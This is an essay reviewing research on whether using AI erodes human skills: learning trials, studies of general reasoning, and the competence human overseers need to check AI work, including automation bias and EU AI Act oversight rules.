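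Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, studied people learning to write cover letters. They randomly assigned people to practise with or without an AI tool and tested their writing a day later. Those who used the tool improved more, although they put in less effort. Members of the public asked to predict the result expected the opposite. In another experiment, practising with AI improved people's writing more than feedback from experienced human editors did.

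A third experiment suggests the reason is that people learned from the AI's example. Some participants only read a cover letter that AI had written and got no practice, yet they did as well on the test as people who had practised with the tool.

People may be able to learn from an answer if it contains something they can use again. This may be a better rule than the one that explanations help and answers harm, which these results don't fit. The steps that lead to the equation 2*x* − 3*y* + 13 = 0 are useful for the next problem about parallel lines, but the equation itself isn't. A good cover letter shows how to open, what to include and what tone to use, and most of that applies to the next letter. The customer-support agents who learned from AI suggestions could also reuse what they read. This rule is only a hypothesis, because none of these experiments compared reusable answers with other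 answers. Lira and colleagues also tested people after just one day, on a kind of writing with strong conventions.

### Changing what people ask for

Two trials from 2026 let people ask for answers but tried to influence whether they did. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, 704 British adults practised ten fraction problems and then did six without help. During practice, most had an assistant that gave guidance by default and full answers only on request. After each practice problem, some received metacognitive feedback, which was meant to help them notice how they were learning. It described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to watch for on the next problem.

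Others could earn points for doing more of the work themselves. A correct answer was worth 10 points if they had asked the assistant for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value. A third group got both the feedback and the points, a fourth used the assistant with neither, and a control group had no AI.

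| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 15% | 58% |
| AI with feedback and reward | 10% | 64% |

People who received feedback solved 5 or 6 percentage points more of the test problems than those who didn't, whether or not they also had the reward. The researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the direction they had predicted, and got a *p*-value of 0.03. The usual two-sided test would give 0.06, just short of significance.

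It is also unclear whether the feedback worked by reducing requests for answers. Requests fell by only about 5 percentage points, or roughly one fewer request for every two people. Even if the link between asking for answers and low scores were entirely causal, a fall of that size would raise the odds of solving a test problem by about 21%, but the observed rise was 51%. Either the feedback also made people more attentive, or chance exaggerated its effect.

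The reward made people consult the assistant less often, but they did no better on the test. This is evidence against the idea that people learn more whenever they use AI less.

People who had the assistant but received no feedback or reward did not do significantly worse than the control group. One possible reason is that they had to ask explicitly for a full answer, and fewer than 40% ever did. In one of the earlier fractions experiments, where answers were easier to get, most of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. But the comparison with the control group is too imprecise to show that this design is safe, because the confidence interval includes a drop of more than half in the odds of solving a problem.

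The logic-puzzle trial varied the price of help. Its 124 participants, all American graduates, had to put six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone, then spent 20 minutes on puzzles in which some could pay to see the correct position of one object, without explanation, and then worked alone again. Each request cost either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point (about 1.5 or 2.7 cents of their bonus).

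People asked for help twice as often when it was cheap (6.7 requests on average, against 3.3 when it was expensive). Between the first and last stages, those with cheap help improved by 1.32 correctly placed objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.95 for those with none. We would expect this order if answers reduce learning, but the evidence is weak, since the difference between cheap help and none has a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.2. In the last stage all three groups were equally accurate, and those who had had cheap help differed only in being slower.

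### Twelve weeks with a help button

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran a much longer trial with chess players. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025) on how “Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders*, the 216 players belonged to chess clubs and had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. They trained at home on the researchers' platform for 12 weeks and could earn up to $150 in bonuses.

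*AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned chess players to two groups. Players in both groups received alerts when a position offered an especially good move, but the alerts didn't reveal the move. After they had moved, the platform confirmed that they had found it or showed them what they had missed and why it mattered. The only difference was that one group also had a button they could press at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

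Poulidis's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, in INSEAD Knowledge, reports that players without the button improved by 64% and those with it by 30%. The difference remained when the researchers tested players again weeks later, according to *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* in Knowledge at Wharton. Few studies of AI and learning involve such long use or test people so late.

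Players with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and this lost practice caused part of the loss. If improvement is proportional to the number of games, playing fewer games would by itself reduce a 64% gain to about 49%. The remaining drop, from 49% to 30%, would then come from learning less in each game.

The button in this trial gave an explanation with every answer, so the trial is evidence against the view that explanations make AI safe for learners. Players without the button also saw best moves and explanations, but only after trying to find the move themselves. Attempting a problem before seeing the answer may therefore matter more than getting an explanation with the answer.

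The button group still learned something. Glessmer notes that both groups improved more than club members who didn't take part. However, the researchers randomised only who got the button, not who joined the programme, so the participants may have been keener than the other members.

### Do people choose the better way?

The chess players used the button for help about 5 times per game in the first week and 11 times in the last, although they knew it was bad for them. One told the researchers that using it wouldn't win games against humans later. More motivated players were harmed less by having the button, but stronger players were harmed no less than weaker ones.

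Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, expected students to learn more if they had to read a textbook before using an AI tutor. In a 25-minute economics session in Berlin, they let some students use the tutor whenever they chose and made others wait 10 minutes for it. Only the students with free access did reliably better than those who had just the textbook. They also scored 0.21 SD higher than the students who had to wait, though this difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.066).

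Students with free access read for nearly 6 minutes on average before asking the tutor anything, then asked questions gradually as they continued reading. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as they could. When the researchers asked how long someone should read before turning to the tutor, each group's average answer was between 15 and 17 minutes, which was a worse approach than the one the students with free access had taken.

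The tasks may explain why the Berlin students made better use of their freedom to get help than the chess players did. A chess player could press the button and win the game. The students had nothing to hand in and couldn't finish early, so the tutor was useful only for understanding the text. Hamsa Bastani suggests making learners wait perhaps 30 seconds for a hint, which might help when they are tempted to skip a problem. Judging by the Berlin result, a delay can also hinder learners who are trying to understand.

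Some people also seem to handle free access better than others. In Berlin, the benefit appeared among students who cared little about being bored (0.50 SD), while the others gained almost nothing. Fischer and colleagues call such comparisons only suggestive. In *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025), a physics experiment with 266 students, help on demand raised high achievers' scores by 0.38 SD but made lower achievers less autonomous as learners. This conflicts with the chess trial, in which skill did not protect players.

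In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) offer a theory of why an extra option can hurt people who fully understand it. In their economic model, AI helps unskilled people succeed now but stops them learning by doing, and resisting the temptation to use it lowers their payoff. Suppose doing the work yourself is worth 10 and using AI is worth 6. Without AI, you get 10. If AI is available and resisting it lowers your payoff by 3, you still do the work but end up with 7. If resisting would lower your payoff by 5, you use AI and get 6. You are worse off in both cases, even though you don't use AI in the first. In the model, AI can also lead people to acquire more skill.

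Some of the chess players seem to have wanted the temptation removed. When the researchers asked those with the button what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% chose training with no tips, which was the most popular answer. That option would also have removed the automatic alerts, so some of them may just have disliked being interrupted.

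## Whether gains and losses spread to reasoning in general

The chess players with a help button learned less chess than the others, but a loss limited to chess matters little to people who don't play. Many people fear that handing work to AI also makes people worse at thinking about anything. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, argue that relying too much on AI raises the risk of cognitive decline and that AI developers neglect this risk. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences, including about 18,000 from 2025, and found none on deskilling. Optimists hope that people who learn from AI will become better thinkers in general.

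### The symmetry argument

Research on cognitive training suggests that neither will happen. The argument has three steps:

1. Practising a task makes people better at that task and its close relatives, but at hardly anything else.
2. People who stop practising lose only what the practice had given them.
3. AI adds or removes practice on particular tasks, so it should change people's skill at those tasks and their close relatives but leave their reasoning in general as it was.

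Suppose ten years of drawing up budgets never made an accountant any better at judging whether a witness is lying. Letting AI draw up the budgets then can't make her worse at it, because that ability didn't come from budgeting.

The conclusion is an inference, because the training studies didn't test what happens when people lose practice. Researchers added a few weeks of practice to people's ordinary lives and found that their general reasoning didn't improve. Most adults may already get all the mental exercise their reasoning needs from their jobs, bills and arguments. An extra course would then add nothing, but losing most of that exercise could still harm their reasoning, much as extra vitamin C does little for someone who eats well but going without it for months causes scurvy.

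The first step of the argument also has exceptions. A year of school raises IQ scores by a few points, and people who learn a statistical rule can apply it to problems the lesson never mentioned. So the argument is most convincing for adults who give AI one or two narrow tasks. It could fail if AI takes over many kinds of task at once or changes habits people bring to every task, or if the users are children who haven't yet learned the basics.

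### Handing over one skill or nine

Suppose Ruth manages a small charity. Her job takes ten skills, such as budgeting, drafting appeals, comparing suppliers and judging whether a project worked, and she scores 70 out of 100 on a test of each. Suppose also that any skill she hands over to AI eventually falls to 50, while her other skills stay the same. If scores on each test have a standard deviation (SD) of 20, that is a loss of one SD.

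| Skills Ruth hands over | Average score on the ten tests | Loss on unrelated problems if each lost skill costs 0.03 SD there | The same, at 0.07 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 68 | 0.03 SD | 0.07 SD |
| Nine | 52 | 0.27 SD | 0.63 SD |

Ruth hardly changed after handing over one skill to an AI assistant, but after handing over nine she does much worse on average, even though no loss has spread from one skill to another. Her colleagues would probably say that she had got worse at thinking, and a reasoning test with varied problems might show the same.

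The last two columns allow for a little spread. Before correcting for publication bias, Sala and colleagues found an average far-transfer effect of 0.03 SD with active control groups. The top of the confidence interval was 0.07 SD. Few studies could detect an effect of 0.03 SD, but nine losses of that size would add up to about a quarter of an SD. This assumes that losing a skill lowers general reasoning as much as a short course raises it, and that the losses add up. After the correction for publication bias, the average effect was about zero, so the sum would also be about zero.

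The example probably exaggerates what happens to most AI users. Ruth would still read the budgets and decide what to spend. Some of the nine skills resemble the one she kept, so practicing that one would help maintain them. She would also have time for other work and might become good at something new. But in each of the trials with fractions, Python, colonoscopy and chess, participants handed over only one kind of task, so none of the trials could have detected losses that build up across several kinds.

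### German adults who seldom read or calculate

The best evidence on broad disuse predates chatbots. *Age and cognitive skills* (Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues, 2025) uses literacy and numeracy tests that 3,263 Germans aged 16 to 65 took in 2011 or 2012 and again about three and a half years later. Earlier research had mostly compared people of different ages at one time. Skills seem to decline from about age 30 in such comparisons, but older people also had different schooling. When the same people were followed over time, average literacy rose until age 46 and average numeracy until 41.

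They then divided the 2,497 people with jobs by how often each person read or used mathematics at work and at home, such as when reading emails or calculating costs. People who used a skill more often than the median person showed no average decline in it up to age 65. Among those who used it less, the decline began in their mid-thirties.

Skill gains also rose with the number of such activities a person did at least once a month. People who did all of them gained about 0.11 SD more per year in literacy and 0.10 SD more in numeracy than people who did none. Adjusting for occupation, education and sex reduced these differences to 0.055 and 0.074 SD per year. If the adjusted differences were causal, a person who let AI take over half of the activities would, after ten years, be about 0.3 SD lower in literacy and 0.4 SD lower in numeracy than otherwise.

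But the researchers don't claim that using the skills caused the difference. They measured use before the change in skill, so a later decline can't explain why someone read less at the start. Still, people with demanding jobs may differ in other ways that help them keep their skills. The study also compared people who use a skill a lot with people who use it little, which isn't the same as observing what happens when someone stops using it. And many AI users read a lot because the assistant produces so much text.

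One result suggests that skills spread a little. People who read more at the start later did better in numeracy, even after accounting for how much they used mathematics, but using mathematics did not predict changes in literacy. Reading may be something many tasks share, since most of the numbers adults deal with come in a letter, a bill or a report. The tests measured only reading and numeracy, so we can't tell from them whether people also became worse at reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

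### Habits that apply to every task

AI might also change how people approach problems. Asking what a claim is being compared with is as widely useful as the law of large numbers, so someone who lost that habit would reason worse on many subjects. Persistence is also widely useful. A person who gives up on a fraction problem after half a minute because an assistant used to answer at once might also give up on a tax form.

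This doesn't contradict the research on training, because the tasks have the habit itself in common. But the experiments by Liu and colleagues didn't include anything like the tax form. The problems people skipped more often after using AI were the same kind they had just done with its help. Liu and colleagues "urge caution" about concluding that AI lowers persistence on all tasks. They could have tested whether the effect spreads by giving a reading task to the people who had practised fractions.

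Most of the evidence on wider habits comes from surveys. For *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics at five North American universities. The students rated how much they used and trusted AI in their coursework, how much they reflected on their work, how much they needed to understand it, and how critically they thought. Students whose AI use was one standard deviation (SD) higher reported 0.66 SD less reflection, 0.41 SD less critical thinking and 0.21 SD less need for understanding. More experience with AI or at university didn't seem to protect them.

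These differences are large, but students who dislike reflecting have an obvious reason to use AI more, and Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that a single survey can show only associations. Their figures also give little support to the idea of a single general habit of thinking hard. On an index from 0 to 1 of how closely two sets of answers are related, critical thinking and need for understanding scored just 0.07. Reflection and trust in AI scored 0.84, close to the 0.90 limit above which researchers doubt that two sets of questions measure different things. The questions about reflection and the questions about AI may therefore partly measure the same attitude. All of them concerned coursework, so a student could honestly report little reflection and still think hard about everything else.

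Lee and colleagues (2025), at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, asked 319 people who use AI at work to describe real examples, 936 in total according to Margondai and colleagues. People who were more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task. Al-Sibai (2025), in *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI*, reported this as people "losing critical thinking skills", but Lee and colleagues asked how much thought people had put into tasks they did with AI and did not test their skills. Less thought may be sensible if the task is trivial and the AI is reliable. Lee and colleagues do warn that automation can leave people's judgement "atrophied and unprepared", but their survey couldn't check whether this happens.

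### A widely cited survey with a misleading measure

The study people most often cite for a general decline is weaker still. In *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people in the UK and reported that those who used AI tools more were worse at critical thinking. Margondai and colleagues describe the outcome as critical-thinking performance. Gerlich's paper refers to "assessed" skills and to the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, a test in which people analyse arguments and evaluate evidence.

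But the questionnaire in the paper's appendix measures critical thinking with eight self-ratings, such as how confident people are that they can tell fake news from real news, and includes no such test. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human skills, correctly lists the measure as self-reported. Four of the eight questions mention AI. One, for instance, asks how often people question the motives behind information from AI tools. Someone who trusts AI will score lower on those four even if they think very critically about everything else.

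The questions about AI use were also broad. They listed virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as examples of AI tools, so someone who often follows film recommendations could count as a heavy user. The participants were far from typical. Gerlich recruited them partly through social media, and 48% had a doctorate.

The numbers are also inconsistent. One table gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49, and another gives it as −0.68. The analysis that is meant to compare critical thinking across levels of AI use has no row for AI use, only for education, gender, occupation and age. In September 2025, Gerlich's *Correction* replaced one table because it duplicated another, and stated that the conclusions were unaffected. Even in the corrected paper, the tables for critical thinking and for activities that require deep thinking have identical figures for education,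 which is very unlikely for two different outcomes.

At best, the survey shows that people who say they rely on AI also say they check information less, so it can't support a claim that AI damages critical thinking.

Surveying people twice is better than surveying them once, but it still can't show whether their skills changed if researchers rely on people's own opinions. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) describes a two-wave survey of office workers by Subramanya and colleagues (2026). Workers who used AI more were more dependent on it, and those who were more dependent felt that their skills had declined more. The researchers did not test whether those skills had declined.

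### Brain activity while writing essays

Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, used electrodes on the scalp (EEG) to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Over four months, 18 wrote with a chatbot, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no tool. Eighteen of the 54 returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used the chatbot wrote without it and those who had used no tool wrote with it.

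Kosmyna and colleagues reported that signals from different parts of the brain were less strongly linked in chatbot users than in people who wrote unaided. In the first session, 83% of the chatbot users couldn't accurately quote from the essay they had just finished. The links stayed weaker in the fourth session, when the chatbot users wrote without it. The researchers called this an accumulation of "cognitive debt".

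Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that such a study needs about 159 people. They also question the statistics in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, whose researchers ran up to 1,000 analyses on pairs of electrodes without explaining how they chose them or exactly how they corrected for the number of tests. Without any correction, about 50 of 1,000 such tests would be significant by chance. The original paper is also inconsistent about who quoted more accurately in the fourth session, identifying the people who had given up the chatbot in one passage and those who had just started using it in another.

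The fourth session is the only part of the study that could show a lasting effect, but it is hard to interpret. People wrote about topics they had already covered, and no group continued with the same tool, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of changing tools from the effect of a familiar topic. Stanković and colleagues also point out that weaker links between brain signals could reflect a change of strategy, a shift in attention or lower motivation rather than less thinking.

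They add that people who used the search engine could quote their essays as well as those who used no tool, which doesn't fit the idea that any outside help builds up a cognitive debt. A simpler explanation is that people remember their own sentences better than a chatbot's. The chatbot users might therefore have forgotten their essays without getting worse at reasoning. The study did not test them on an unrelated problem.

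### Children who are still learning the basics

An adult who loses her arithmetic skills by relying on AI can usually relearn them faster than she first learned them. A child who never becomes fluent in reading or arithmetic lacks this advantage and will struggle in every subject that depends on them. The common elements theory itself predicts this wide harm, because basic skills are the elements that most later tasks share.

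Estimates of the effect of schooling indicate how much might be at stake. Changes in school-leaving laws suggest that a year of school adds about 2 IQ points, so ten years would add about 20. If AI did a fifth of pupils' work over those ten years, and they learned nothing from that fifth, they would end up 4 points lower, or about 0.27 SD. This is only an illustration, since it assumes that every part of schoolwork contributes equally and that pupils do nothing useful with the time they save.

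It isn't clear that young children use AI in this way. On the mathematics platform ALEKS, ten- and eleven-year-olds did not start to rush through problems that a chatbot could solve, although older students did. An AI tutor helped older pupils in Sierra Leone, and AI could also help young children learn the basics. The risk depends on whether children use AI instead of practising or to practise more.

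### Calculators, search engines and satellite navigation

People had similar worries about earlier tools. Plato thought that writing would weaken memory, and many parents later thought that calculators would weaken arithmetic. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, Hembree and Dessart (1986) with 79 studies and Ellington (2003) with 54, as evidence that using calculators in school improved students' calculation and problem-solving skills.

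Part of that improvement was in tests where students could use a calculator. Ellington found clear gains in those tests. When students couldn't use one, the results were mixed, though she found no sign of harm. Hembree and Dessart found that using calculators alongside ordinary lessons improved the average student's pencil-and-paper work in every grade except fourth (ages nine to ten in the US), where sustained use seemed to hinder basic skills. One bad result among many could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if tools do most harm to children who are still learning the skills those tools replace.

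For search engines, the best-known evidence is a set of experiments by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011). They reported that people remember information less well if they expect to be able to look it up later. Other researchers have repeatedly failed to reproduce parts of these findings, as Margondai and colleagues note, so *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) is wrong to call them "a confirmed precedent" for harm from AI. Even if the effect is real, a person who forgets a fact that is easy to look up hasn't become worse at reasoning.

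Satellite navigation offers a better example of loss. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) found that people who habitually used it had worse spatial memory, and that heavier use was associated with a steeper decline over three years. Satellite navigation may not have caused the decline, since people whose sense of direction is failing may rely on it more. If it did, people lost the ability that the device replaces, as the symmetry argument predicts.

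Research on older people seems to point the other way. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) combined 57 studies of 411,430 adults, whose average age was about 69 at the start. People who used digital technology had 0.42 times the odds of cognitive impairment of people who didn't. If 20% of the non-users were impaired, about 9.5% of the users would be. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for education, income and health.

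The difficulty is that people often give up computers because their minds are failing. In studies that followed people over time, which reduces this problem, the rate of cognitive decline was still 26% lower among users. But dementia can develop for years before diagnosis, and may make new technology hard to use during those years.

A newer meta-analysis, *Associations of internet use and specific patterns with cognitive function* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), gives a further reason for doubt. It found that older internet users did better on cognitive tests, with an odds ratio of 1.49, or about 0.22 SD by the paper's conversion formula (ln 1.49 × √3 / π). The association was about as strong for entertainment (1.46) as for practical uses such as banking and looking things up (1.38). If the internet protected people by making them think, we would expect the practical uses to help more.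 The similar results better fit the idea that people in good mental health do more of everything online, although differences between the studies could hide a real difference between entertainment and practical use.

These findings make it unlikely that using digital tools causes rapid general decline. They are weaker evidence about AI, because a calculator or navigation system takes over one skill, whereas an AI assistant can take over nine of Ruth's ten skills. Margondai and colleagues also suggest that AI may differ because it composes whole arguments, but they present this as a hypothesis with little good evidence so far.

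### A study that could settle the question

According to *The Cognitive Divergence*, no study has followed the same people through several years of AI use while measuring their ability to concentrate or write. It concludes that this gap is "more troubling than reassuring", but a lack of studies isn't evidence of either harm or safety.

To settle the question, a study would need to compare people who hand over different amounts of work to AI. Few people would agree to give up AI for three years, but a large employer introducing AI agents in stages could randomly choose which offices get them first. Some offices would use AI for one kind of task, some for nearly everything, and some would wait. An education authority could do the same with schools. Many people in the waiting groups would use AI at home, so researchers would need to record everyone's use and estimate the effect of the difference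 in use between groups, much as economists did with Norway's school reform.

Everyone would take supervised tests without AI at the start and then once a year. The tests would cover the tasks that some people had handed over to AI, closely related tasks, and several kinds of unfamiliar problem. They would also include a dull, difficult task with hidden errors, unrelated to anyone's job, to see who gives up and who checks for mistakes. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for people with AI, compared with those still waiting for it.

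| Hypothesis | Tasks handed over and close relatives | Unfamiliar problems | Persistence and checking elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects stay local | Worse | No difference | No difference |
| Local losses add up | Worse | Worse, mainly for people who hand over many kinds of task | No difference |
| AI weakens general habits | Worse | Worse, even for people who hand over one kind of task | Worse |
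| AI improves general reasoning | Better or worse | Better | Better or no difference |

After the last test, some people in each AI group, chosen at random, would work without AI for a month and take the tests several more times, to distinguish lost skill from a temporary lapse in attention.

The study would have to be large for a finding of no difference to mean much. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.1 SD, researchers would need about 1,570 people per group (2 × (2.8 / 0.1)²). Comparing people with similar scores on the initial test would reduce this to about 560 per group if initial and final scores had a correlation of 0.8 (1,568 × (1 − 0.8²)). The real number would be higher, since colleagues in the same office resemble one another and some people would leave.

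The researchers would also need to record which parts of each task people did themselves, not just which AI product they used, because the products would change a great deal over three years.

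## What a person needs to know to check AI work

Losing one skill may leave a person's general reasoning intact, but it matters a great deal if their job is to check an AI that does that kind of work. Overseers are people responsible for checking AI work and for correcting or stopping it. They include programmers who review AI-written code, doctors who read scans with AI, auditors, and safety staff at AI companies who look for dangerous behaviour in new models.

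Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions about housing benefit, and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors misses 4, and one who catches 50% misses 10. Their employer may not notice the difference, because a reviewer who reports 10 errors could have found all of them or only half.

If a better AI made only 5 errors, the reviewer who catches 80% of errors would miss 1 on average and the one who catches 50% would miss 2.5, so the difference in their skill would matter less. But the remaining errors might be harder to spot, and a reviewer who rarely finds any may stop looking carefully. If the better reviewer's catch rate fell to 20%, she would miss 4 of the 5 errors, as many as she missed with the worse AI.

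### What EU law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. Developers must build these systems so that overseers can understand their abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and overrule their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act doesn't specify how much competence they need.

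These duties do not apply yet. In June 2026, the EU adopted an amendment that postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a guide by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

The amendment also weakened a duty that was already in force. Before, organisations had to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Now they only have to support staff in developing it, and don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

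### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Psychologists saw the problem with this kind of job long before chatbots. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants, where engineers automated what they could and left the rest to people. Operators had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

An operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual but has had less practice. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions. One who is out of practice tends to overshoot, and then can't easily tell whether odd readings come from a fault in the plant or her own mistake.

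Bainbridge thought the same was true of diagnosing faults. People most easily recall knowledge they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. She doubted that classroom lessons without practice could replace this experience. She also reported a worry that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, which their successors would never have done.

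Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's behavior, but someone who has to take over without warning doesn't have that time. A programmer may be in a similar position when software fails at night and an AI wrote most of it the week before.

People also struggle to stay attentive when errors are rare. Bainbridge cited research in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If the housing-benefit reviewer spends three minutes on each decision, she will come across an error about every two and a half hours when 20 in 1,000 decisions are wrong, and about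 every ten hours when 5 are. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

She based her argument on earlier research and ran no new experiment, but some later evidence fits it. The airline pilots in the Boeing 747 simulator could still fly by hand reasonably well but had trouble keeping track of their position. The fall in detection at the Polish colonoscopy clinics may be another example, though that study couldn't establish the cause.

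Bainbridge also called the monitor's task "impossible". She argued that if a computer has the job because it decides faster and better than a person, the person can't check in real time whether its decisions are right. This is convincing for a chemical plant, where the process keeps running while the person checks. But her conclusion doesn't apply to all AI work, because someone reviewing a report or a program can usually spend an afternoon running tests and looking things up.

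### Doctors who get wrong advice

The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* directly tested people checking AI work. In 2025, it gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For a random half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically.

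About 70% of the doctors consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors whose AI advice contained errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, the first group scored about 28 points lower on those cases.

Part of that difference reflects the benefit of correct advice, which the other doctors had on the same cases. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show how much of the difference came from being misled and how much from lacking good advice. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* also found a large gap. Clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one.

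*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined the same 60 sets of images with and without AI. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. So people may overlook what a machine doesn't flag, as well as accept what it wrongly suggests. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

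In the mammogram experiment, experience only partly protected radiologists from a supposed AI's wrong suggestions. But the experiment probably overstates the danger in hospitals. The supposed AI was right on the first ten images, which encouraged the radiologists to trust it, and then wrong on 12 of the next 40. Systems in clinical use make errors far less often.

People defer to human experts as well as to machines. In another experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* cites, the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that AI explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, and that trainees and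 non-specialists agree with wrong answers more often.

Even so, a system that sometimes misleads people can be well worth using. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, breast screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and reduced the work of reading images by 44%. A hospital that judged this system only by how doctors respond to its mistakes would reject it.

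### Anthropic's engineers on supervising AI

Engineers at AI companies were among the first people to spend much of their working day overseeing AI. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers that August and interviewed 53 of them about how they used its AI model, Claude. On average they used it for 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20%. They usually checked the rest, especially when the stakes were high.

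Some worried that they were losing the skills they needed for this checking, a problem the company calls the "paradox of supervision". One pointed out that an engineer who tracks down a difficult fault reads a lot of irrelevant code and learns how the system works along the way. When Claude goes straight to the fault, the engineer doesn't learn this. A security engineer called one of Claude's solutions "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would have seen what was wrong with it.

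A senior engineer said they mainly used AI where the right answer was already familiar to them, and that they had gained that familiarity by programming "the hard way". Junior programmers may not get the same chance to learn, which is much the same worry Bainbridge had about plants that rely on former manual operators. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the developers who used AI fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most.

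Other engineers at the company were less concerned. One admitted to getting worse at programming but thought "those skills could come back if they ever needed to". Research on relearning partly supports this, since people usually regain a skill faster than they first learned it. But an overseer needs the skill when an error appears, and may not realise that it has faded. Another engineer questioned whether anyone would go back to programming without AI. That is a good reason not to regret losing the ability to write code by hand, but someone may still have to judge code that an AI wrote.

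The survey shows what these people thought, but nobody tested their skills. Their answers weren't anonymous, and staff with strong views may have been more likely to respond. The best models they had were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which are now well out of date. The company's records do show that people were already stepping in less often. Between February and August 2025, the number of actions its programming tool typically took in a row without human input rose from about 10 to 21.

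### Why a general course is unlikely to be enough

If employers gave overseers a course in critical thinking or AI literacy, the evidence on how skills transfer suggests it would help them catch only the errors they can detect with the rules it teaches. Learning to ask for a comparison group, for example, won't help a programmer notice that a function is in the wrong place, or a radiologist recognise that a shadow is a tumour.

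Suppose Nadia, the trainee at the city council, is checking a report in which an AI concludes that a mentoring scheme reduced truancy. The report compares pupils in the scheme with similar pupils outside it, so it passes the test a critical thinking course would have taught her. But the analysis left out every pupil who changed school during the year, and in this city the pupils who leave the scheme's schools tend to be the ones who were skipping lessons. To find the mistake, Nadia has to read the analysis closely enough to see that those pupils are missing, and know enough about local schools to realise that their absence distorts the result.

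A course on AI literacy can still give people a reason to check, by teaching them that a chatbot may invent a source or that fluent writing is no sign of accuracy. But it can't teach a doctor which symptom rules out the disease a chatbot has just suggested.

The doctors in Pakistan had taken such a course and still did worse with faulty advice. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because all the doctors in the trial had the training, and without it they might have been even more gullible. No study described here has compared whether people find errors in AI work better after a general course or after training in the relevant field, so the case against general courses is inferred from research on other kinds of learning.

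### When checking is easier than producing

Overseers don't always need to be able to do the work themselves. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone who can multiply can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051, without knowing how to find the numbers. If much AI work can be checked this way, people could lose the ability to produce it and still oversee it well.

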